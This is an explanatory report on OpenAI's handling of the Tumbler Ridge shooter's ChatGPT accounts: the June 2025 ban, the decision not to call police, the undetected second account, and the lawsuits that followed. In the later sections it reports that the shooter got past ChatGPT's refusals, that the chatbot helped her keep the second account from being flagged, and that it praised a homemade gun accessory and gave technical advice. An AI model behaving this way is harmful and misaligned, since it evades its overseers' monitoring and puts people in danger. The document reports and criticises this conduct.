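# Sam Altman's apology to Tumbler Ridge and OpenAI's decision not to report the shooter to the police

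## The shooting at Tumbler Ridge and how OpenAI watches for violent users

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people, six of them children, in a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a mining town of about 2,400 people in northeastern British Columbia, Canada. Eight months earlier, OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, had closed an account belonging to Van Rootselaar over conversations about gun violence. It had considered telling the police but decided against it. When this became public, ten days after the attack, the Canadian government demanded an explanation. OpenAI has since changed its rule for contacting the police, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologized to the town. Families of the victims and the province of British Columbia have sued. Much of the argument is about what a company should do when its software detects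 signs of violence in a conversation that hardly anyone else can read.

### The attack and the number of victims

Van Rootselaar first shot and killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at the family's home. She then went to her former school, Tumbler Ridge Secondary School, where she shot and killed six more people before killing herself. The school had 191 pupils that year, and the town's mayor, Darryl Krakowka, said, "I will know every victim." It was the deadliest school shooting in Canada since the one at the École Polytechnique in Montreal in 1989.

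B.C. RCMP's *RCMP publicly confirm victims of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) gives the official list of the dead. The RCMP, or Royal Canadian Mounted Police, is Canada's national police force and also polices Tumbler Ridge. Five of the six people killed at the school were children aged 12 and 13, and the sixth was a 39-year-old woman who worked there as an education assistant. In total, the victims were six children, including the boy killed at the home, and two adults.

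Many reports give nine dead, but they don't all count the same people. On the day of the attack, the police announced ten deaths, including the attacker's. They had mistakenly counted a living victim, who CJDC-TV's *10 people dead, including suspect and 25 injured after school shooting* said had died on the way to hospital. Stories from the first evening, such as Global News' *9 dead, shooter dead, 25 injured in Tumbler Ridge, B.C. school shooting*, therefore have one victim too many. The RCMP corrected the count the next afternoon, as Q107's *Tumbler Ridge shooting* notes. Nine then became the correct total including the attacker, and the headline of CTV News' *RCMP provide an update on Tumbler Ridge, B.C. mass shooting* (2026) should be read that way.

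Reports also differ on the number of injured. In a correction to their Canadian Press story, Joannou, Shen and Depner (2026) put it at 27. Reports that give 25 seem to leave out the two people with the worst injuries, since Q107's *B.C. school shooting 'one of the worst mass shootings' in Canada* lists two seriously injured and 25 others. Van Rootselaar had shot both. They were still in hospital three days later, according to B.C. RCMP's *Investigative update on Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). One of them, a 12-year-old girl, has a permanent brain injury and stayed in hospital until October.

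### Who can read a ChatGPT conversation

When someone posts a threat publicly on social media, a classmate, a relative or a stranger can see it and call the police, and the police can come across it themselves. When someone makes a threat in a conversation with ChatGPT, the only other people who can read it work for OpenAI or one of its contractors, unless the user shows it to somebody.

OpenAI says on its help pages that a limited number of authorized staff and contractors may open a user's conversations for only four reasons: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to give support or fix a fault, to handle legal matters, and to improve its models (users can opt out of this last one). The company logs every access. After a user deletes a conversation, OpenAI takes up to 30 days to erase it and can keep it longer for security or legal reasons. Conversations in "temporary" mode never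 appear in the user's history, but OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes.

OpenAI introduced parental controls in the autumn of 2025 that let parents link their accounts to a teenager's, but even these parents cannot read what the teenager writes. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI began alerting parents with linked accounts only in July 2026 when it closes a teenager's account over violence. Neither measure existed in June 2025, when OpenAI closed the account of Van Rootselaar, who was then 17.

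People tell a chatbot things that they would not post, and a company that passes on what they write may lose their trust or discourage someone from asking for help. In its August 2025 post *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI gave the "uniquely private nature" of ChatGPT conversations as its reason for not reporting users at risk of self-harm to the police. But this privacy also means that if OpenAI does not report a threat to other people, there is usually no bystander who could.

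### From a conversation to the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 28, 2026) is the fullest public account of how the company handles violent users. OpenAI posted it after the shooting and Altman's apology, so it is not a reliable guide to every detail of what happened in June 2025. The company's August 2025 post is closer in time but much shorter. Both posts describe the same process, in which software flags a conversation, people review it and may close the account, and in a small number of cases the company goes to the police.

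The process begins with the usage policy, which every user accepts. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, prohibit using its products for threats, for terrorism or violence, and for developing, buying or using weapons. In June 2025 an earlier version applied, from January of that year. Violence is allowed as a subject. People ask ChatGPT about wars and crimes in the news, write thrillers with it, or tell it how angry they are with someone, and OpenAI wants to permit all of that while refusing help with a real attack. Searching for violent words would therefore do little to identify violations, because they depend on what the user intends, which is often unclear from a single message.

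OpenAI's software scans conversations for possible breaches. It includes classifiers, which are programs trained to sort text into categories such as "harmless" and "violent threat", and reasoning models, which can work through a longer passage before classifying it. Some simpler checks use blocklists and hash-matching, which recognizes copies of files already known to be harmful. When the software finds a possible breach, it puts an automated flag on the conversation or account, which means only that a staff member should review it. Outsiders can also report users, according to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026), but this probably contributes little for private conversations, which outsiders seldom see.

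Trained reviewers then read the flagged passage and the conversation around it, and look for any pattern in the user's behavior over time. They can dismiss the flag, pass the case on for closer examination, or find that the user has broken the rules. OpenAI has not published how many reviewers it has, though in August 2025 it called the team small. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that has to search millions of messages and cannot keep up. If that is right, how quickly a person sees a flagged conversation depends on staffing as well as on how good the software is.

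OpenAI usually responds to a serious breach by banning the user's account, and the user can appeal. A ban alone doesn't stop someone from opening another account, so OpenAI also runs repeat-violator detection, a system meant to recognize banned users who come back. OpenAI acknowledged in the April post that most enforcement, including bans for violence, stays between the company and the user. Family, teachers and police may therefore not know that OpenAI has judged someone too dangerous to keep as a customer.

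Cases with signs of serious real-world harm get a more thorough investigation. Staff rate the risk against fixed criteria, and experts in mental health and behavior help with difficult cases. If the investigators conclude that there is a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm, OpenAI refers the case to the police, giving them the user's identity and conversations on its own initiative, without a court order.

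OpenAI can ban a user without referring them to the police because the two decisions require different judgments. To ban someone, a reviewer has to decide whether the user broke a rule, and the evidence for that is in the chat. To refer someone, the reviewer has to predict what a stranger will do next, using only that person's messages to ChatGPT. Failing to refer a dangerous user can lead to deaths, but a false alarm may send armed officers to the home of somebody who was writing a story. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so even a test that is rarely wrong about any one of them would produce many false alarms. OpenAI flagged Van Rootselaar's account, had it reviewed by a person and banned it in June 2025, but did not alert the police because it judged that the case did not meet its threshold for a referral.

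Police can also request users' conversations, which is different from a referral, where OpenAI contacts the police on its own initiative. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 government requests for the content of users' conversations or files between January and June 2026, 620 for other user data, and 28 in emergencies. But police need a reason to ask about a particular person, so requests are of little use when the only warning sign is inside the conversation. Referrals are meant to cover those cases, and they are no longer rare. Constantin reported that OpenAI made more than 200 in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI has promised a first Community Safety Report on its work against violence for early 2027.

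### The people involved and the order of events

The apology went out under the name of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and a co-founder. According to an Associated Press report carried by Newsday, the letter was dated Thursday, April 23, and appeared the next day on a local news site and on the social media account of David Eby, then the premier (head of government) of British Columbia. Eby was one of OpenAI's most prominent critics after the shooting. He later called an early election, which his party lost to the B.C. Conservatives in October (Weichel, 2026, *B.C. Conservatives win majority government, CTV News declares*). Lorne Doerkson took the oath as premier on November 20 (Joveski, 2026, *Doerkson sworn in as B.C. Premier and unveils his cabinet*).

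The central federal figure is Evan Solomon, who was Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation when the story broke. *AI minister summons OpenAI safety team to Ottawa after Tumbler Ridge tragedy* (Osman, 2026) reported on February 23 that Solomon had summoned OpenAI's safety team to ask at what point the company passes on a threat. Three other ministers joined him at the meeting on February 24. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, sent the company's written answer on February 26, and it is the main first-hand source for what OpenAI did in June 2025.

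The RCMP investigated the shooting and would also have received any referral from OpenAI in 2025. It already knew Van Rootselaar from earlier calls to the home, which makes it harder to know what one more report would have changed.

Much of the record dates only from the autumn of 2026. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Owen, 2026) covers the lawsuit that Eby's government filed in California the day before the election call. That same week, the American magazine *Mother Jones* published what it presented as the contents of Van Rootselaar's conversations with ChatGPT. The magazine did not disclose its sources (The Canadian Press, 2026, *‘Horrifying’*), so its account needs more caution than a court document would. In October, American authorities charged a 30-year-old from Washington state with conspiracy, and *‘I shot them’* (Holliday, 2026) reports the arrest.

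| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | OpenAI bans Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account and does not tell the police |
| February 10, 2026 | Van Rootselaar kills eight people in Tumbler Ridge, then herself |
| February 20, 2026 | The press discloses the ban and the decision not to call the police |
| February 26, 2026 | OpenAI writes to Solomon, explaining the decision and promising changes |
| April 23, 2026 | Altman dates the letter of apology, which becomes public the next day |
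| April 29, 2026 | Families of victims sue OpenAI |
| September 2, 2026 | Lawyers for victims file thirty more lawsuits |
| September 21, 2026 | British Columbia sues OpenAI in California |
| September 24, 2026 | *Mother Jones* publishes what it presents as the contents of the conversations |
| October 6, 2026 | US prosecutors announce the arrest of an alleged accomplice |

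## How OpenAI reviewed the account in June 2025 and decided not to call the police

The public learned of OpenAI's private review of Van Rootselaar's account only after the shooting. The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) first reported it, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter and a company spokeswoman. OpenAI gave its own version in O'Leary's letter to the Canadian government six days later and in short statements to other news outlets. Victims' families and the province of British Columbia have since added allegations in the complaints that opened their U.S. lawsuits. These allegations are claims the plaintiffs hope to prove, not court findings.

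The sources all agree that software flagged the account, people reviewed it, and OpenAI banned it without telling the police. There is less evidence about what happened between the flag and the ban.

### From the conversations to the ban

Over several days in June 2025, Van Rootselaar described scenarios involving gun violence to ChatGPT, according to the Journal's unnamed sources. OpenAI has been vaguer. 1130 NewsRadio's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* reports that the company spoke of misuse in "furtherance of violent activities".

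Families who sued in April 2026 alleged in one complaint that OpenAI's system had flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning" (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). MobileSyrup (2026) presented the same words as an admission by OpenAI, but Bond attributes them to the lawsuit. The difference matters because O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had found no "credible and imminent planning" in the account. Even if the flag carried that label, it would show only how software had sorted the conversation, and a category that covers both "activity" and "planning" could include a user who had planned nothing.

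O'Leary confirmed that OpenAI's automated system flagged the account and that the company then sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken the usage policy and whether the case warranted a police referral. In an email reported in the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI said it had considered alerting the Canadian authorities but that the activity fell short of the "higher threshold" for doing so.

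The Journal is the main source on the staff debate. It reported that about a dozen employees discussed what to do, and that some of them saw the writings as a sign of possible real-world violence and urged OpenAI's leaders to alert the Canadian police. The leaders decided against it. The Journal didn't name the leaders or report how many of the employees wanted a referral or how long the discussion lasted.

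In O'Leary's letter and its press statements, OpenAI confirmed that it flagged the account, had people review it, banned it and considered referring it to the police. It neither mentioned nor denied a disagreement among a dozen employees, so the magazine Mother Jones slightly overstated the case when it wrote in April 2026 that OpenAI had later confirmed the events the Journal described.

The account of the last two steps, the ban and the decision not to refer, comes from OpenAI itself. O'Leary gave only the month, and it is unclear whether OpenAI closed the account before, during or after the debate. She wrote that the company judged the case on "what we could see" when it banned the account. This suggests that the reviewers used the conversations and any other information OpenAI had about the user, and that the company did not reconsider its decision later.

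### What "credible" and "imminent" required

The spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI would have reported the account if the activity had amounted to a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. The company has repeatedly used the words "credible" and "imminent" since then without publishing a definition of either, and it declined to answer Mother Jones's written questions about how it assesses such cases. We can only infer what the words meant to a reviewer in June 2025 from their ordinary sense and from what OpenAI later changed.

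"Credible" presumably meant that a reviewer had to believe the user was serious and might be able to carry out the threat. This is hard to judge from text, because the facts that would distinguish a novelist from someone preparing an attack are mostly outside the conversation, such as whether there are guns in the house or whether the person has frightened anyone before. The local police had some of those facts. The Journal reported that officers had visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. There is no indication that OpenAI's reviewers knew this. They had to decide whether the threat was believable before they could contact the police, who were best placed to find out.

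OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether its reviewers took "imminent" to mean within hours, days or weeks. The attack came about eight months after the review. Unless Van Rootselaar already had an earlier date in mind in June 2025, an attack was not imminent in the ordinary sense. A reviewer could have applied the test correctly and still decided not to report someone who went on to kill eight people. If so, the test was at fault, and better-trained reviewers would not have helped much.

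A case also had to meet both conditions, so it failed if a reviewer was convinced that a user was serious but saw no sign of when the user might act.

O'Leary's letter is the best clue to how the staff looked for credibility and imminence. She wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible (see below), because a user "may not discuss the target, means, and timing" of an attack and might still be dangerous. This implies that these details carried considerable weight under the earlier criteria. She did not write that a case had needed all three, so the staff may have weighed them without requiring each one.

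A named school and a gun within reach make a threat more believable, and a date shows whether it is close, but these details work badly as a requirement because many dangerous people will not supply them. Someone still months away from an attack may not have chosen a place or a day, and someone who has chosen has good reason to keep quiet, since OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse help with violence. When Mother Jones tested this in the spring of 2026, its reporter asked ChatGPT how to keep a rifle running reliably during heavy use, without giving a purpose, and received seven points of advice. Users who leave out their reasons can get more help this way, and they also give reviewers little to act on.

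The Journal described the June conversations as repeated and violent, and said they worried people whose job was to read such material. If the conversations included neither a target nor a date, OpenAI's criteria would have weighed heavily against a referral to the police. The next section covers the evidence on whether they included either.

O'Leary's letter also refers to "credible and imminent planning", whereas the spokeswoman said "credible and imminent risk". A person can pose a serious risk without having a plan, so if the reviewers looked for evidence of planning, they applied a narrower test than the one OpenAI gave the press. The difference may only be one of wording, but OpenAI has not said which test its staff used.

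The ban also made it harder to apply a test of imminence, which works best when the company can keep reading what a user writes. A user who is vague in June may mention a date in the autumn. After closing the account, OpenAI could see what the user wrote next only if the user opened another account and the company noticed. A threat assessment source told Mother Jones that people often get around a ban and carry on.

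### The policy of August 2025

On August 26, 2025, about two months after the ban, OpenAI published its post on users in mental and emotional distress. OpenAI wrote that if its reviewers found "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", the company "may refer it to law enforcement".

This is close to the threshold that the spokeswoman later described for June. It omits the word "credible", though reviewers would be unlikely to report a threat they didn't believe, and it still includes "imminent". If the June case had made anyone at OpenAI doubt the need for imminence, the published policy did not reflect that by late August. O'Leary said only that the criteria changed in the "several months" before February 2026.

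OpenAI told users in the policy that it "may" go to the police when a case met the test, which did not commit it to doing so.

OpenAI also wrote in its August post that "human reviewers" would determine whether a threat was imminent. According to the Journal, in June employees who had seen the conversations made their case to company leaders, who then decided. Both can be true, since a company can let reviewers assess a threat and leave the decision to call the police to someone more senior. But OpenAI did not mention in the post that leaders could make that decision or that they had recently done so.

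The team was trained in OpenAI's usage policies, which prepared them better for deciding whether to ban someone than for judging whether a stranger was likely to shoot people. O'Leary wrote in February 2026 that mental health and behavioral experts "now" help with difficult cases, which suggests that the reviewers in June 2025 did not have that help.

The post sharply distinguished harm to others from self-harm, which OpenAI said it was not referring to the police. Specialists in violence prevention don't see the two as so separate. Mother Jones described suicidality as a core factor in many mass shootings and reported that Van Rootselaar had a history of suicidal thoughts. It isn't known whether she wrote about suicide in the conversations OpenAI reviewed. If she did, the reviewers would have had to treat those passages as a reason for privacy and others as a possible reason to call the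 police.

### OpenAI's reasons and the specialists' reply

OpenAI said it did not refer the account to police because the case did not meet its threshold. It gave the Journal more general reasons for having a high threshold, saying that it weighs the risk of violence against users' privacy and the distress an unnecessary police visit can cause a person and their family. O'Leary made a similar point about protecting the great majority of users, who use ChatGPT responsibly.

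The privacy argument is weaker for this user than for users as a whole. If the Journal is right, about a dozen employees had already discussed the conversations, and OpenAI had decided to ban the account. The user's identity and messages were still private from the state, which matters because the police have powers over people that OpenAI doesn't.

Michael German, a former FBI agent who investigated violent extremism and now campaigns for civil liberties, has no stake in OpenAI but supports the worry about unnecessary visits. He told Mother Jones that this kind of monitoring produces many false alarms, and that in many cases the police have responded badly to the reports they did receive. Even a low threshold for reporting might therefore fail to stop dangerous people. German said companies should still be liable if their products encourage people to do harm.

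Threat assessment specialists respond that institutions have long feared making a wrongful report, and that this fear is dangerous. Mother Jones interviewed five leaders in the field in the United States and Canada, most of whom asked not to be named. One, who works in American law enforcement, said that organizations worried about someone have internal hurdles and misgivings about the police, and so "talk themselves out of it". By then they have documented and discussed the concern, and the person may still go on to kill. The magazine noted that investigations of many mass shootings have found that a relative, teacher or coworker saw a warning sign and didn't pass it on.

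This pattern closely fits the Journal's account of June 2025, though hindsight makes it look more conclusive than it is. Nobody investigates the cases where people discuss their worries, don't report them, and no violence follows, and there may be a great many of these. The pattern shows that people sometimes fail to report their worries before a massacre, but not how often a report would turn out to be justified.

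The specialists have a better argument, which doesn't depend on hindsight. Anyone who sees only one side of a person will be uncertain about them, and a threat assessment team can gather information from schools, families, doctors and police records before deciding what to do. On this view, OpenAI's uncertainty about Van Rootselaar was a reason to pass the case on. The company only needed to recognize that somebody else could find out more, even if it couldn't predict an attack. Passing the case on need not have meant sending armed officers, either.

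How well this would have worked depends on whether the referral reached a team that knows how to make quiet inquiries or whichever patrol officer was on duty. OpenAI probably didn't have a suitable Canadian contact in June 2025, since O'Leary promised in February 2026 to establish direct points of contact with the country's police. A person with direct knowledge of OpenAI's safety operations also told Mother Jones that what triggers a referral can vary with each country's regulations, but nobody has shown that this affected the Canadian case.

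Some critics doubt that OpenAI was weighing anyone's welfare. A source in Canadian law enforcement told the magazine that the ban looked like an attempt to "limit their corporate risk" by leaving the user to find another chatbot. But the person with knowledge of OpenAI's safety operations said its safety leaders take preventing harm very seriously. Both sources spoke anonymously, and the magazine disclosed that its parent organization is suing OpenAI over copyright.

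### The dispute over who decided

The Journal reported only that "leaders" had made the decision. The lawsuits have since put names to them.

In April 2026, seven sets of plaintiffs sued OpenAI and Altman. The Star's *Families of Canadian mass shooting victims sue OpenAI, CEO Altman* (2026) describes a complaint alleging that members of the safety team concluded the user posed a credible and imminent threat and recommended contacting the police, but that Altman and other leaders overruled them. The complaint cites the Journal's article for the internal discussions, so it is not an independent source for them.

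The plaintiffs in the thirty complaints of September 2, who include pupils and teachers present at the shooting, allege that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team reviewed the conversations, found a credible threat of gun violence "against real people" and recommended alerting the RCMP. They allege that the company's global affairs team then blocked the referral. Chris Lehane, a veteran political strategist, heads that team, which handles public relations, public policy and political relationships. Jay Edelson, the plaintiffs' lead lawyer, told Bond that Lehane was concerned about the political and public relations fallout. Lehane is not a defendant.

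In one of these complaints, a seventh-grade teacher is more cautious about Lehane's role than Edelson was. The teacher alleges, "on information and belief", that either Lehane or someone who reported to him made the decision, and that Altman ratified it. Lawyers use that phrase for claims that a plaintiff believes to be true but does not know first-hand.

British Columbia filed its own suit on September 21. The province alleges that safety staff recommended calling the police and that Altman and other leaders overruled them, according to *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which draws on the Guardian. The province bases this allegation on the whistleblowers who spoke to the Journal. It did not have the shooter's conversations to check the claim against. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel,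 2026) reports that Attorney General Niki Sharma said OpenAI had refused to hand them over.

There are many complaints, but much of their account of the debate comes from the same few people who talked to one newspaper. The Journal reported that "some employees" urged a referral, which leaves open the possibility that colleagues disagreed. In the lawsuits, the families' lawyers go further. They attribute the recommendation to the safety team or its members, and they identify the unnamed leaders as Altman and, in the September complaints, Lehane's department. The lawyers may have evidence for these additions that they haven't made public. Until they produce it, the claim about Lehane's department has less support than the claim that some staff wanted to call the police.

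Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered the September complaints for the company. He told Bond it was "absolutely false" that Lehane "was involved with our original referral decision" or that OpenAI's investigators report to Lehane "in any way". Kwon also called it "completely untrue" that the people making these decisions fail to prioritize safety, or that "political" or "public relations" factors play a part. He said the Intelligence and Investigations team and the legal department, which both report to him, set the standards for police referrals and apply them to difficult cases. MobileSyrup also quotes Kwon as saying that automated systems leave the hardest decisions to human judgment, under standards meant "to minimize discretion".

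These denials are specific about Lehane and the reporting line but less complete on the rest. The plaintiffs had allowed that someone under Lehane might have made the decision. Kwon's denial of political motives contradicts their explanation, but it doesn't directly address whether such a person was involved. In the passages that Bond and MobileSyrup quote, Kwon did not say who made the decision in June 2025, mention Altman's part in it, or dispute that investigators had recommended a referral. He may have had legal reasons to say no more, with dozens of lawsuits pending.

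Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, made a broader criticism to Bond. Marple objected that the only people examining the safety systems are the ones who make money from them. Marple was on the team the year before the review, so this is not evidence of what happened in it. But the criticism would apply whether Lehane, Kwon or Altman made the final decision, since all three are company executives.

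What the investigators concluded may matter more than who made the decision, and the plaintiffs' wording on this varies. In the complaint that The Star describes, they allege that staff found the threat both credible and imminent. The September allegations quoted by Bond describe the threat as "credible", with no mention of imminence. A Vancouver law firm working on the new suits told the press that the safety team had identified "a credible threat of imminent gun violence". The Journal's sources had spoken more loosely, of an indication of potential violence.

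OpenAI maintains that the case did not meet its threshold for referral, which required a risk to be both credible and imminent. If the investigators found that the risk was both, whoever stopped the referral did not follow the company's own rule. If they found it credible but saw no sign that an attack was near, the leaders applied the rule, and the objection is to the rule itself. The reviewers' written assessment, if they made one, and the messages among the dozen employees would be the best evidence of what the investigators found.

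## The second account and what the conversations contained

After OpenAI banned Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account in June 2025, Van Rootselaar set up another. OpenAI disclosed this on February 26, 2026, in O'Leary's letter to Solomon. The Associated Press (2026) reported the same day that the company discovered the second account only after the RCMP announced the shooter's name. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI shared the account with the police upon finding it.

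### How OpenAI missed the account

OpenAI had a system to detect repeat violators at the time. According to O'Leary, it covered users who tried to open a new account after losing one for violating the policy on violent activities. Van Rootselaar was such a user, but the system missed her. Global News quoted O'Leary's promise to strengthen it. Solomon said OpenAI had also promised a report on new systems for identifying high-risk offenders, according to the regional news site rdnewsnow.

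O'Leary did not explain how the system tries to recognize a returning user or why it failed here. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a full description would help people get around it. But OpenAI has not yet said when the second account opened or what share of returning users it catches, and it could do so without revealing much about how the system works.

OpenAI found the second account after Van Rootselaar's name became public, so something in the company's records probably connected the account to her. If OpenAI already knew her name from the first account, it could have run a similar search in June 2025 and repeated it later. If it didn't know her name, a police referral in June would have given officers less to work with, and they might have had to trace the user themselves. Name searches are less reliable when many users share a name, but Van Rootselaar is not a common one.

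### What Mark Follman reported

For seven months after O'Leary's letter, the public knew that a second account existed but not what was in it. Mark Follman, the national affairs editor of Mother Jones, published the first description of both accounts' contents on September 24, 2026. Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*, interviewed Follman for CTV News the next day. Follman said he had reviewed "significant portions" of the shooter's ChatGPT history and had spoken with multiple sources who knew about the matter. Because he didn't name them, readers can't tell how he got the conversations, or whether somebody with an interest in the case chose which portions he saw.

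OpenAI reviewed the first account in June 2025. Follman reported that the last exchanges took place about eight months later, on February 10, 2026, the day of the attack, and were about school shootings. It's unclear how often Van Rootselaar used ChatGPT in between. Harrison Dupré (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Tried to Hide ChatGPT Giving Extremely Specific Advice* that the chatbot appeared to have been the teenager's close confidant in the months and weeks before the murders.

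Follman reported that OpenAI closed the first account because Van Rootselaar had asked for advice about mass-killing scenarios with a "famous real-world mall as the target", according to The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026). If this is right, the reviewers knew of a target at the time of the June decision, a detail O'Leary later said a dangerous user might leave out. The Canadian Press mentions no date for an attack. A real location makes a scenario look less like fiction, but thrillers have real settings too, and a 17-year-old in a remote town may have had no way of reaching a famous mall. A reviewer could reasonably have found the conversations alarming without seeing an imminent threat in them.

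A warning to the mall would not have protected anyone in Tumbler Ridge. A report in June could have helped only by drawing police attention to the shooter herself, regardless of which place she had named.

Follman described the rest of the material but didn't always say which of the two accounts it came from. It included discussions of firearms and explosives, long violent fantasies about mass killings, and talk of becoming notorious in the media and online. Van Rootselaar had also uploaded graphic images of deadly violence and of self-harm. Follman's interview doesn't establish whether the self-harm images were among the material that OpenAI's staff reviewed in June. If they were, that would matter a good deal, because suicidality is linked to mass shootings.

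U.S. District Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley, who is hearing the lawsuits in California, wrote in a December 3 ruling that the user had "identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues" (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026). OpenAI therefore did not have to infer the user's age or state of mind from indirect signs, at least in the conversations where she wrote about them.

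Follman told Vennavally-Rao that ChatGPT sometimes pushed back or refused to engage, but that Van Rootselaar got past the refusals and in some cases got it to produce violent content it had first declined to write. Follman also reported that the chatbot helped Van Rootselaar avoid having the second account flagged.

A refusal blocks one answer, and only the user knows about it unless the software also flags the conversation. Someone who repeatedly asks about killing people and is sometimes refused has arguably given a stronger warning sign than someone who asks once. It isn't clear whether OpenAI's systems took repeated refusals into account.

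Follman published a second article on November 19, again citing unnamed sources. According to *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'* (Owen, 2026), the article describes a September 2025 exchange in which Van Rootselaar uploaded a photo of a homemade gun accessory, and ChatGPT praised it and later gave technical advice. OpenAI had closed the first account in June, so this exchange presumably comes from the second. That would mean Van Rootselaar was back on ChatGPT within about three months of the ban and more than four months before the attack.

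Readers must rely largely on Follman for this account, because he had seen the conversations but could not show all of them. Corley's ruling gives his account some support. OpenAI and Altman had asked her to keep the chat logs sealed, and she called a blanket request "particularly inappropriate" because media coverage had already made many of the communications public. Her ruling concerned secrecy, not the accuracy of the magazine's quotations, but she is unlikely to have given this reason if the published exchanges looked nothing like the real ones. She ordered that the logs be released on December 8, apart from some conversations about weapons and explosives. Outsiders will then be able to check most of Follman's reporting, including what he left out.

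### Whether OpenAI flagged the second account

Follman said he had spent months sending OpenAI detailed questions and asking for interviews, and that the company declined to answer anything about this reporting. He singled out the second account, asking, "Was it flagged? If not, why not?" He also asked what OpenAI did about the account if it was flagged. The company did not respond to The Canadian Press in September and did not immediately respond to Owen in November. As of December 5, it had still given no public answer.

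O'Leary's letter doesn't answer it either. She wrote that OpenAI discovered after the attack that the perpetrator had used a second account, which tells us only when the company connected the account to Van Rootselaar. Software could have flagged the account months earlier, and a reviewer could have read it, without anyone at OpenAI realizing they had already banned the user.

What went wrong depends on whether the software flagged the second account and whether anyone read the conversations. If the software never flagged the account, it missed the sort of material it had caught in June, and OpenAI needs better classifiers. If it did but nobody read the flag, that would suggest a shortage of reviewers. Pulitzer Center's description of a tiny team that cannot keep up makes this plausible, but it isn't evidence about this account. If somebody did read the conversations and left the account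 open, OpenAI made a second decision about Van Rootselaar that it has never mentioned.

OpenAI has resisted several attempts to make it disclose more. British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered the company to produce documents for an investigation into the shooting, and OpenAI asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). In the California case, OpenAI argued that the logs should stay sealed because of B.C. privacy law, the RCMP's investigation and the U.S. Stored Communications Act, which restricts the disclosure of users' electronic communications. Corley rejected each argument. She noted that the RCMP had not asked for secrecy and that the province opposed it. She also found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT.

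The police probably know more than the public does. When The Canadian Press asked whether the RCMP had seen the conversations, Staff Sergeant Kris Clark did not answer directly, but said every company that had received a request for information had complied. That fits with O'Leary's statement that OpenAI gave the police the second account. Clark's reply doesn't show whether the police also have OpenAI's internal records of flags and reviews, which would settle Follman's question.

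### Why the second account changes the case

In April 2026, Mother Jones could still write that OpenAI had banned the account "and moved on". In that account of events, the company's leaders made one decision, in June 2025, and people could argue about whether it was correct. OpenAI can defend that decision by pointing out that no attack was imminent.

The defense does not cover the months that followed. Van Rootselaar kept writing to ChatGPT, so OpenAI's systems held new evidence about her through the autumn and winter. The attack was still remote in June, but it was hours away by the last exchanges. Even a reviewer who required an imminent threat might have reported the later conversations after reading them in time and finding signs of preparation, if there were any. Follman's reporting suggests there was a great deal to read, though the conversations may look more obviously threatening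 now than they would have to a reviewer who did not know an attack would follow.

The ban also meant that a reviewer who opened the second account without knowing about the first would have had to judge the shooter's conversations without the June flag, the discussion among a dozen employees or the earlier scenarios. OpenAI could have avoided this by leaving the first account open and watching it, but it would then have knowingly kept serving her. A ban makes more sense if the company can recognize a banned user who returns.

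A lower referral threshold might have sent the first account to the police in June, but for the same reason it would have done nothing about the second unless the software flagged those conversations and a person read them. Critics of the June decision usually blame executives for overruling their staff. The second account points to more ordinary problems with detection and perhaps staffing, which could have left Van Rootselaar unreported even if every executive had wanted to call the police.

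Follman's articles also widen the complaint against OpenAI. In the June story, the company's fault, if it had one, was not reporting a dangerous person to the police. The articles raise the possibility that its product also gave her practical help after the company had decided to stop serving her.

### Reactions in Ottawa and British Columbia

The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) covered the reaction of Niki Sharma, then British Columbia's attorney general. On Friday, September 25, the day the first article came out, she said she had written to the federal government, which controls criminal law in Canada, to ask for changes to the Criminal Code. She wanted a "clearer pathway" for holding individuals and corporations accountable for what AI does. She said it was up to the RCMP whether to pursue charges against OpenAI.

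Eby, who was campaigning for re-election, went further, saying criminal charges should follow if the reporting was accurate. Both politicians belonged to a government that had sued OpenAI three days before the article appeared, so neither was neutral. But the article gave the province details that OpenAI had refused to provide.

Solomon, the minister responsible for AI, confirmed that he and the justice minister, Sean Fraser, had received Sharma's letter. He called the account "horrifying" but would not discuss the conversations while the RCMP was investigating. His office said he had not previously known about the specific conversations in the article. He apparently learned of them from the magazine, although he had been questioning OpenAI about the case since February and the company had found the second account by then.

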